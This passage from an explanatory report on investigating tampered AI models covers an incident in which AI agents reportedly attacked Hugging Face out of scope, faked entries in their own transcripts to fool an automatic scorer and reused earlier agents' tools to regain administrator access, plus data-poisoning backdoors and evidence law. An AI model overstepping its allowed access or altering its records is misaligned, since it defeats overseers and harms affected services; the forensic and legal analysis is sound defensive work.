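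This check was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They had too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol was one of the two models under investigation. They found no case of it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed.

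The records were not fully trustworthy either. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only small, obvious fakes and might have missed more skilful ones. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that no manipulation it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may concern different sets of logs, but neither explains the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues describe specific altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI gave them, so an investigator should assume that agents can alter at least some of their own records.

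OpenAI's own search was too large for any outsider to repeat. According to Arent, who attended the conference talk, the company reviewed more than 7 billion records of agent runs, using over 3 million hours of GPU time. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

### "No evidence of tampering"

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small hosted applications). This was the most important sentence for the many developers who build on those models. How far they could rely on it depends on what the company had examined.

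| Material | Reported check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Container images and published software packages | Digests compared with the expected ones | They matched |
| Source code | Review of changes, branches and automated workflows | No unauthorised change shipped |
| An internal database | Network flow logs and the examined machines | Read, but no writes or bulk copying found |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | The disclosure does not describe one | No evidence of tampering |

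The first row is the strongest, because comparing digests would have revealed any change. The company could say the same about the public models only if it had compared their files with digests recorded before 9 July and stored beyond the intruder's reach. The later finding about motive makes tampering less likely, since agents trying to cheat on a test had little reason to alter other people's models. But on 16 July nobody at Hugging Face knew who the attacker was or what they were after.

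Small differences in wording matter too. noze writes that the review found no unauthorised changes or branches in the source code. According to OpenAI's report, however, the agents modified a private repository and proposed a change, which started an automated job but was never merged or released. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes more carefully that no unauthorised change "shipped", and adds that the agents still obtained permission to write. OpenAI also describes an agent storing stolen files in a public dataset repository, so the original sentence can't mean that the agents wrote nothing to the public site.

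### When the suspect works there

An insider's logins are genuine, so access logs look normal. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with one team's training runs. The company had dismissed the intern that August. It rejected online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. In November it sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The intern reportedly denied the accusation.

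ByteDance's public statement included no logs, altered code or damaged checkpoints. The company may have had good evidence, but outsiders could not tell whether it had only tied the changes to the intern's account or had also shown that nobody else was using that account. A lawsuit makes an accusation more serious, but it adds no proof until a court tests the claim.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company promised tighter controls and began publishing Grok's prompts, but it did not name the person responsible.

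A prompt change fits the sudden start of the behaviour and is much easier to confirm than poisoned training. But the prompts that xAI published afterwards couldn't show what the earlier prompt had contained, or who had changed it. The claim that the change was unauthorised needs separate proof, because a log can identify the account that saved the change, but only messages and interviews can show whether a manager had approved it.

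| Case | Who or what the company identified | What it published | Who else could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Two models, and many individual agents | Detailed timelines and excerpts from the agents' records | Each company had part of the evidence; three outside researchers saw a selection |
| ByteDance | One intern | A short statement | The court |
| xAI | An unnamed person | The time of the change, a description of it and later prompts | Users could see the behaviour but not the access logs |

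### Why the usual clues are weaker

An attacker who poisons public text never has to connect to the victim's systems, as someone breaking into a server does, so anyone who can publish on the web is initially a possible suspect. The attacker may have published the text months before training and years before anyone noticed the effect, by which time most access logs are gone. Web archives can sometimes narrow down the publication date, as they could for the repository in the DeepSeek case. Site registrations and repository accounts may then lead to the attacker.

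Investigators used to narrow the list of suspects by the skill an attack required. Few people could plant a backdoor directly in a model's weights, so a neat edit suggested a well-funded laboratory or a government. An AI model can now do this for less than two dollars, so a sophisticated edit reveals little about who ordered it. Infrastructure is becoming less useful as evidence for a similar reason. According to noze, the agents that attacked Hugging Face never set up their own server. They passed commands through public datasets, text-sharing sites and other free services that millions of people use.

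The remaining clues are access, inside knowledge and purpose. A backdoor that responds to a random string could be useful to anybody, but one that responds to an unannounced project's code name narrows the suspects to people who knew the name. If a backdoor weakens code for a single customer, investigators can ask who wanted to attack that customer. An attacker can forge these clues too, but needs the relevant knowledge to do so.

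### When an AI system is the actor

An AI system may also have done the tampering. A person may have ordered the harmful act, or set a goal that the system pursued in a way nobody expected. The resulting file or log entry can look the same in both cases, so investigators need the system's instructions, the full record of its actions and any recorded reasoning to tell them apart.

In the Hugging Face case, these records favour the second explanation. The tasks told the agents to use one specified software flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another route. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and took part anyway. Hugging Face's logs also contained a sign of restraint. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its timeline, told Forlini that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

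An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weaker evidence than a record of what it did, and Dubach recommends treating such explanations as leads. In this case, at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. Their stated reason was always to fool the automatic scorer, and the researchers saw no agent that wanted to fool people. Altered records could still mislead an investigator, which is another reason to keep logs where agents cannot reach them.

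Agents can also use one another's tools. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's report, agents running on a third model found key material and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. An investigator who matched tools to attackers in the usual way would have blamed the wrong model.

Identifying the model does not settle who is responsible. Dubach points out that people chose the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions. In Lin's terms, the agents carried out the act, and OpenAI is the strongest candidate for the party ultimately responsible, although no one there ordered an attack. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged the company under the US computer crime law.

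### Four suspects in the firm's case

The suspects include the publisher of the original model, the contractor, an employee of the firm, and an intruder. For each pair of suspects, the investigator looks for evidence they would expect to find if one were responsible but not if the other were.

| Pair | What would separate them | Finding so far |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher or contractor | Whether the same data causes the fault in another publisher's model | It does, which favours the contractor's data |
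| Publisher or employee | Whether the signed download has the fault before the firm trains it | It does not |
| Publisher or intruder | Whether other users' copies of the download have the fault | The firm's copy is clean, so there is nothing to compare |
| Contractor or employee | Whether the examples were in the file when it arrived | They were, according to the transfer service's digest |
| Contractor or intruder | Whether the contractor's own staff were using the account | Unknown |
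| Employee or intruder | Whether the login came from an employee's device, at a time when that employee was working | Unknown |

The publisher is no longer a suspect. The fourth finding doesn't completely clear the firm's staff, because an employee could not have added the examples after delivery but could have got into the contractor's systems beforehand. The contractor might also have copied the examples in good faith from a poisoned public repository.

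The contractor agrees to hand over its drafts, its login records and the history of its account with the AI assistant. A backup from the evening before delivery contains 11,700 examples. The delivered file contains the same 11,700 plus the 300 bad ones, which somebody added at 2:10 a.m. through the account of a freelance programmer who worked for the contractor.

The assistant's history shows that half an hour earlier, someone using the same freelancer's account had asked for database code for this customer that skipped the usual input checks, and for a comment that would reassure a reviewer. An accident or a copied repository would not explain that request. The assistant was running as an ordinary chat, with no agent tools or standing instructions, so it wrote the bad code because someone asked for it. The investigator can now report with high confidence that someone used the freelancer's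 account to plant the behaviour deliberately.

Identifying that person is harder. The login came from a rented server that the freelancer had never used, and her account was protected only by a password that had already leaked. The freelancer says she was asleep. She lets the investigator examine her laptop, which has no trace of the session, but she could have used another device. The code follows the firm's current style guide, but the firm had sent the guide to everyone working on the contract, and an intruder could have read it in the freelancer's account.

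An intruder seems more likely than the freelancer to have done the tampering, though confidence in this is low, and the intruder could be an employee of the firm. There is no evidence yet of a sponsor. The hosting company knows who paid for the server but will not disclose the name without a court order.

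## Would the evidence stand up in court or in an official inquiry?

Suppose the firm sues the contractor for breach of contract in a US federal court to find out who rented the server, and the judge lets it subpoena the hosting company. The records show only a prepaid card and an invented name. The firm can still pursue the contractor, but it must first persuade the judge to let a jury hear the investigator's findings.

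No court seems to have published a ruling on evidence that somebody tampered with a model's weights or training data. ByteDance's suit against its former intern raised the issue, but no published judgment seems to discuss the technical evidence. Lawyers therefore have to rely on the rules for other kinds of expert and digital evidence.

### Expert opinions

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider five things before admitting scientific testimony: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it in print, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A method need not satisfy all five.

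Edwards and colleagues want AI forensics to adopt principles from digital forensics: keep the data unchanged, document errors, use published and accepted procedures, produce consistent results and rely on experienced investigators. An investigator who follows these principles will meet much of the *Daubert* test. But the test also covers a method's error rate, and measuring that is harder than documenting known errors.

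Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as printed for the U.S. House of Representatives, the side calling an expert witness must show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by committee chair Judge Jesse Furman (2026), many courts had treated these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, so a 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule.

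The amendment was also aimed at overstated forensic testimony. Capra (2024), the professor who drafts rules for the committee, recalls that a report by the US president's science advisers convinced him that courts needed safeguards against it. A court can therefore exclude a conclusion that goes beyond what the expert's method supports, even if the method is sound. In the firm's case, the likelihood ratios of 3 and 7 came from percentages invented for illustration. An expert could not tell a jury there was a 68% chance of an attack, because no measurements support that number.

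In criminal trials, Rule 704(b) also forbids experts to say whether the defendant had the intent that the crime requires. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a prosecution expert could not explain an opinion by telling the jury an absent analyst's findings. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may even rely on such findings, and that most have ruled that an expert may not. Prosecutors who charged someone over the firm's model should therefore expect to call both examiners.

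### Files and logs

A party that offers a file as evidence must show that the file is what the party claims. Under Rule 901, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. Since December 2017, a qualified person has been able to sign a certificate instead of coming to court, under Rule 902(14) for copies of data and Rule 902(13) for records that a system generates. Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives website contents and a security system's entry records as examples of system-generated records.

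The official notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016) accept matching hashes as reliable proof that a copy is exact, but warn that a certificate proves only authenticity. If prosecutors produce an exact copy of a defendant's hard drive, for instance, the defendant can still argue that somebody else put the files there. Similarly, a certificate from the transfer service would not show who was using the contractor's account.

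*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability by letting parties authenticate evidence with proof that a process produces an accurate result.

The rule against hearsay can also exclude logs. It generally bars statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove they are true. A statement here means something a person asserts, so the rule covers an engineer's typed note but usually not an entry that a computer writes automatically. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records if someone with knowledge made them at about the time of the events, as a regular part of the business, and the other side can't show that they are untrustworthy.

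| The firm's evidence | Likely route into court |
|---|---|
| The transfer service's digest and upload time | Certificate for a system-generated record |
| Copies of the weights and training data | Certificate that the hashes match |
| The contractor's claim that its engineers wrote everything by hand | Not hearsay when the firm uses it against the contractor |
| The request for unsafe code in the assistant's history | An instruction, which asserts nothing, so usually not hearsay |
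| The firm's email approving the release | Business record, if the firm routinely recorded approvals that way |
| The investigator's report | The investigator testifies, because a report written for a lawsuit is not a routine record |

### Proposed rules for AI evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI tool. It may not apply when a technician who knows nothing about the tool presents its output. In 2025 the rules committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to output offered without an expert.

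According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, public comment on the proposal ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and in June 2026 the senior rules committee sent it back for more study. By then Furman's committee had narrowed its scope from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence, and had added that the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert after all.

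The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the symposium is partly meant to decide whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The rule was not in force in early December 2026 and may never take effect.

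The draft is still a good guide to what a sceptical judge would want to know about a backdoor scanner. Under its notes, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the tool in similar circumstances, which records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side can get access to it. If nobody can explain how the tool reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless validation studies show a low error rate. Rule 707 would probably not apply to the unsafe code that the firm's model writes, because the firm would present the code as an example of the model's behaviour, not as an opinion for the jury to believe.

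The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), on evidence fabricated by an AI system. A party claiming that an AI forged a log would need evidence of forgery, such as an entry that doesn't match a digest held elsewhere. The other side would then have to show that the log was more likely than not genuine. The rule would suit disputes like the one over the OpenAI agents' transcripts, some of which contained faked entries. The committee is keeping the draft in reserve because such disputes are rare. In a survey described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges had dealt with one.

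Ontario may move faster. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* on 3 November that the province's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text that month. Ontario's Evidence Act already presumes that a record-keeping system is sound if an independent business stored the record in the ordinary course of its work. This presumption would cover the transfer service's log, but the firm would have to show that its own storage system had been working properly.

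### How much proof is enough?

Evidence that a judge admits may still fail to prove the case. The amount of proof required depends on the decision.

| Decision | Usual threshold | What the evidence must show | Is the firm's evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Reasonable concern about safety | The model writes dangerous code | Yes |
| Open a regulatory investigation | Varies by law, but usually grounds for suspicion | The product may be dangerous or break the rules | Yes, if a regulator has authority over it |
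| Hold the contractor liable | More likely than not | It delivered data that broke the contract and caused a loss | Probably |
| Convict the freelancer | Beyond reasonable doubt | She planted the examples, with the required intent | No |
| Publicly blame a foreign government | No fixed legal threshold | That government ordered or supported the attack | No |

The firm can withdraw the model without knowing who was responsible. If the firm is wrong to withdraw it, it loses some time and money, whereas leaving a dangerous model in use could expose the customer to attack. In the civil case, the firm may not need to prove that anyone planted the fault deliberately, because it can argue that the contractor promised handwritten, usable code and delivered 300 examples that did harm. A criminal court could send the wrong person to prison, so it requires much stronger evidence of identity and intent.

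Several fairly strong findings can also add up to a weak case. Suppose a prosecutor has to prove four facts: the examples caused the fault, someone wrote them for that purpose, the defendant was using the account, and she knew what she was doing. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Courts do not attach a number to reasonable doubt, but a one-in-three chance of error is too high. In the firm's case, the first two facts are close to certain, but the third is more likely false than true.

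Governments that blame another state for an attack may also rely on intelligence that they would never show a court.

### Which methods would survive a challenge?

The table ranks the methods from strongest to weakest by how well their results would withstand questioning from a well-prepared opponent.

| Method | What it proves | Is the error rate known? | Tested against an adversary? | Reference material needed | Can the other side reproduce it? |
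|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Files are identical, or the holder of a key signed them | Yes for accidental matches, which are practically impossible; no for stolen keys | Yes, extensively | A trusted digest or public key | Yes, within minutes |
| Tests of descent | Two models' weights share an origin | Yes for the exact test, less precisely for others | Partly; rearranged weights defeat the exact test | Usually both sets of weights | Yes, with the weights |
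| Pipeline logs | What a system recorded, when and through which account | No general rate | Depends on who could edit the log | Digests held by an outsider | It can check the log but not repeat the events |
| Data traceback | Which data caused a behaviour, if retraining confirms it | Measurable in a small case; poorly known for large models | Partly | The training data, code and settings | Yes for a small fine-tune, rarely for a large model |
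| Watermarks | A known mark is present in a model or in text | Yes, if the secret predates the dispute and the controls are good | Yes, with mixed results | The secret and a dated commitment to it | Only if the owner reveals the secret |
| Backdoor scanners | A model deserves closer examination | Only roughly, from small tests | Yes, and attackers have evaded some | Often clean models or training details | Usually, with the weights and the tool |

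Hashes come first because the calculation requires no judgement and both sides can repeat it. An opponent would have a better chance of challenging the source of the reference digest or the security of the signing key. Hashes also prove very little. In the firm's case, they show that the contractor's file did not change after delivery, which matters only because the file contains the bad examples.

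The exact test of descent has the strongest statistical basis of the remaining methods because, if its assumptions hold, the investigator can state how often it would wrongly link two independent models. It would do well under *Daubert*, particularly if an independent laboratory repeated it. The version that tolerates rearranged weights relies on a conjecture, which an expert would have to disclose. But in many tampering cases, nobody disputes where the model came from.

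Courts are used to logs, and lawyers know how to question the people who keep them. But logs vary so much in quality that they could belong almost anywhere in the table. A log whose digests are held by an outside witness is nearly as strong as a hash as evidence, but an administrator under suspicion could have rewritten an ordinary one. Missing entries also matter, since the firm's own storage log had expired before anyone looked and the case now depends on a record that another company happened to keep.

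Data traceback ranks next because, unlike influence scores, retraining without the suspect data tests the cause directly. Nobody could afford to repeat a frontier model's pretraining several times for this test, so an expert in such a case would have to rely on influence scores or partial reruns.

Watermarks can provide strong statistical evidence in theory, but the results depend on a secret key that one side controls. Even with a dated commitment and good controls, the other side needs a way to check the calculation. It can't check the result from the detector that found the assistant's watermark in the contractor's text, because the developer keeps the key secret. The firm should rely instead on the assistant's history, which contains the request itself.

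Backdoor scanners come last. Their published error rates come from tests on small sets of models, and most positive results can still be wrong if backdoors are rare. But once a scanner has found a trigger, an expert can demonstrate its effect without mentioning the scanner. A jury could watch the firm's model write safe code for one customer and unsafe code for another, and the contractor's expert could repeat the demonstration with new requests.

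### Weights, data and trade secrets

To repeat these tests, the opposing side needs the weights, the training data or both, which their owners may claim are trade secrets. US judges usually handle such claims with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. In a criminal case, the defendant can inspect relevant items that prosecutors hold, but may need a subpoena for weights held by a company.

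In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court considered the same conflict in a murder case, *State v. Pickett*. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, whose owner regarded the source code as a trade secret. The court ordered that the defendant's experts be given access to the code under a protective order. Its reasoning would apply well to a backdoor scanner. It would also support access to a model's weights, although experts would have to run tests on the weights instead of reading them like source code.

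Most of the recent court orders against AI developers have come from copyright suits. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give news publishers and authors 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Those records contain the model's outputs. No published order seems to have given an opposing expert access to a leading developer's weights.

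OpenAI had already let the publishers' experts search training data on machines it controlled. In November 2024 the publishers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the experts' work. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested. A tampering case would need a more neutral arrangement, such as an offline computer at an independent laboratory, with someone recording the digest of every file before and after the examination.

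Under Rule 706, the judge can also appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question. The expert could hold a watermark key or test secret weights without revealing the key or the weights to a competitor. This is a weaker safeguard than letting each side repeat the test, because the parties must trust the expert's work. If an owner wants to use a result but refuses any meaningful check of it, the judge has good reason to exclude it.

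The firm's case is comparatively easy because anyone can download the original model, and the contractor's expert can repeat the fine-tuning cheaply. The 40,000 examples contain confidential customer code, so the expert works on a sealed machine under a protective order.

### Does computer crime law cover insiders?

Banerjee and Aarne write that, as far as they know, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is "legally untested" against authorised employees who subvert models. That appears correct, but courts have applied the act to employees who sabotaged ordinary computer systems.

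One part of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a system, or part of one, without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who misuses information they are entitled to obtain does not "exceed authorized access", so an employee who poisons a dataset through a normal login might not be liable under that part. Another part punishes anyone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. This second part doesn't require unauthorised access, and the act defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data or a program.

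In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT manager argued that his job allowed him to delete files. The appeals court upheld his conviction because nobody had authorised the damage. In March 2025 a jury convicted Davis Lu, a software developer, of planting code that locked out his employer's staff when the company disabled his account. A judge later sentenced him to four years in prison.

Poisoning a model looks similar, though a defence lawyer could argue that the model is undamaged because it still runs and has learned exactly what its data taught it. An employee whose job is to choose training data could also claim that a change was within their discretion. The hardest case would be a chief executive who ordered a secret loyalty, because prosecutors would have to establish who had the power to authorise it. Banerjee and Aarne think the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign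 government is involved. But that act protects trade secrets, so it is less useful for an open model whose weights anyone can download.

The law applies more clearly to whoever tampered with the firm's data. An intruder with a stolen password would have had no permission to use the contractor's systems. If the freelancer tampered with the data herself, prosecutors could rely on the part of the law about damage.

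### What developers must keep and report

Most of the evidence in the firm's case survived by luck, because the law does not yet require most developers to preserve it. The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to record events automatically, and providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. It also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for many systems.

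Under the same act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner for deaths and some other cases. It must then investigate, and it may not, without first telling the authorities, alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. That rule would forbid the mistake the firm nearly made of retraining over the faulty model.

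Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under a voluntary code of practice, the suggested deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules against these developers, including by demanding documents and access to a model for evaluation.

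California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a backdoor before it hurts anyone may therefore not have to report it under that provision. The state's attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation.

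| Law | Would it require the firm to report? | Who can investigate or enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably not, because a coding assistant is not normally high-risk | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | No, the firm's model is too small | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | No, for the same reason | The state's attorney general |

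The FBI can investigate a suspected crime, and the Federal Trade Commission can demand records if a company may have misled its customers. But the US has no AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes to find their causes rather than whom to punish. Such a body could examine a tampered model without having to prove guilt. For now, contracts partly make up for this. The firm could have required its contractor to keep drafts, login records and hashes for several years.

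### Two versions of an expert's statement

Even admissible evidence has to make sense to the people deciding the case. Edwards and colleagues expect AI forensics to inherit a problem from investigations of cloud computing, where jurors may struggle with the technical concepts. Experts can be tempted to solve it by sounding more certain than they are. One version of the investigator's statement might read:

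> The firm's model was hacked. Statistical testing proves with 99.9999999% certainty that the contractor's data infected it, and an AI backdoor scanner confirmed this. The freelancer wrote 300 poisoned examples so that criminals could break into the customer's systems. She added them to the file at 2:10 a.m. There is no other possible explanation.

The percentage comes from misreading a p-value of 10^-9 as the chance that the expert is wrong. The test that produced the p-value linked the weights to the firm's training run but did not show which data caused the fault. The scanner found a candidate trigger, which repeated requests then confirmed. No evidence shows that the freelancer was the person using her account. At her criminal trial, Rule 704(b) would bar the expert from testifying to her intent.

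A better statement takes longer to read:

> The firm is paying me to determine whether its coding model has a hidden fault, what caused it and how it got there. I kept a digest of every file I examined, and the contractor's expert has had access to the same files on a sealed computer. The model wrote unsafe database code for 94 of 100 requests that named the customer and for 2 of 100 that named another customer. A second examiner, working separately, got 91 and 3. In my opinion, 300 examples in the contractor's dataset caused this fault. I retrained the model three times without them, and it wrote unsafe code for an average of 4 in 100 requests naming the customer. When I instead removed 300 other examples chosen at random from the same dataset, also three times, the average was 94. I cannot rule out that someone also edited the model's weights directly, but the training data is enough to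 produce the fault. The delivered file has the same digest as the one the transfer service recorded, so the examples were in it when it reached the firm. They are missing from the contractor's backup of the previous evening, and the contractor's records show that someone added them at 2:10 a.m. through a freelancer's account. Half an hour earlier, someone using the freelancer's AI assistant account had asked for code for this customer without the usual checks, and for a comment that would reassure a reviewer. I do not know who that was. The login came from a rented server that the freelancer had not used before, and her password had already leaked. I found no trace of the session on her laptop, but she could have used another device. I have not relied on the backdoor scanner or the text watermark for any of these conclusions. If the contractor's expert repeats the retraining and the fault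 remains without the 300 examples, I will reconsider my opinion about the cause.
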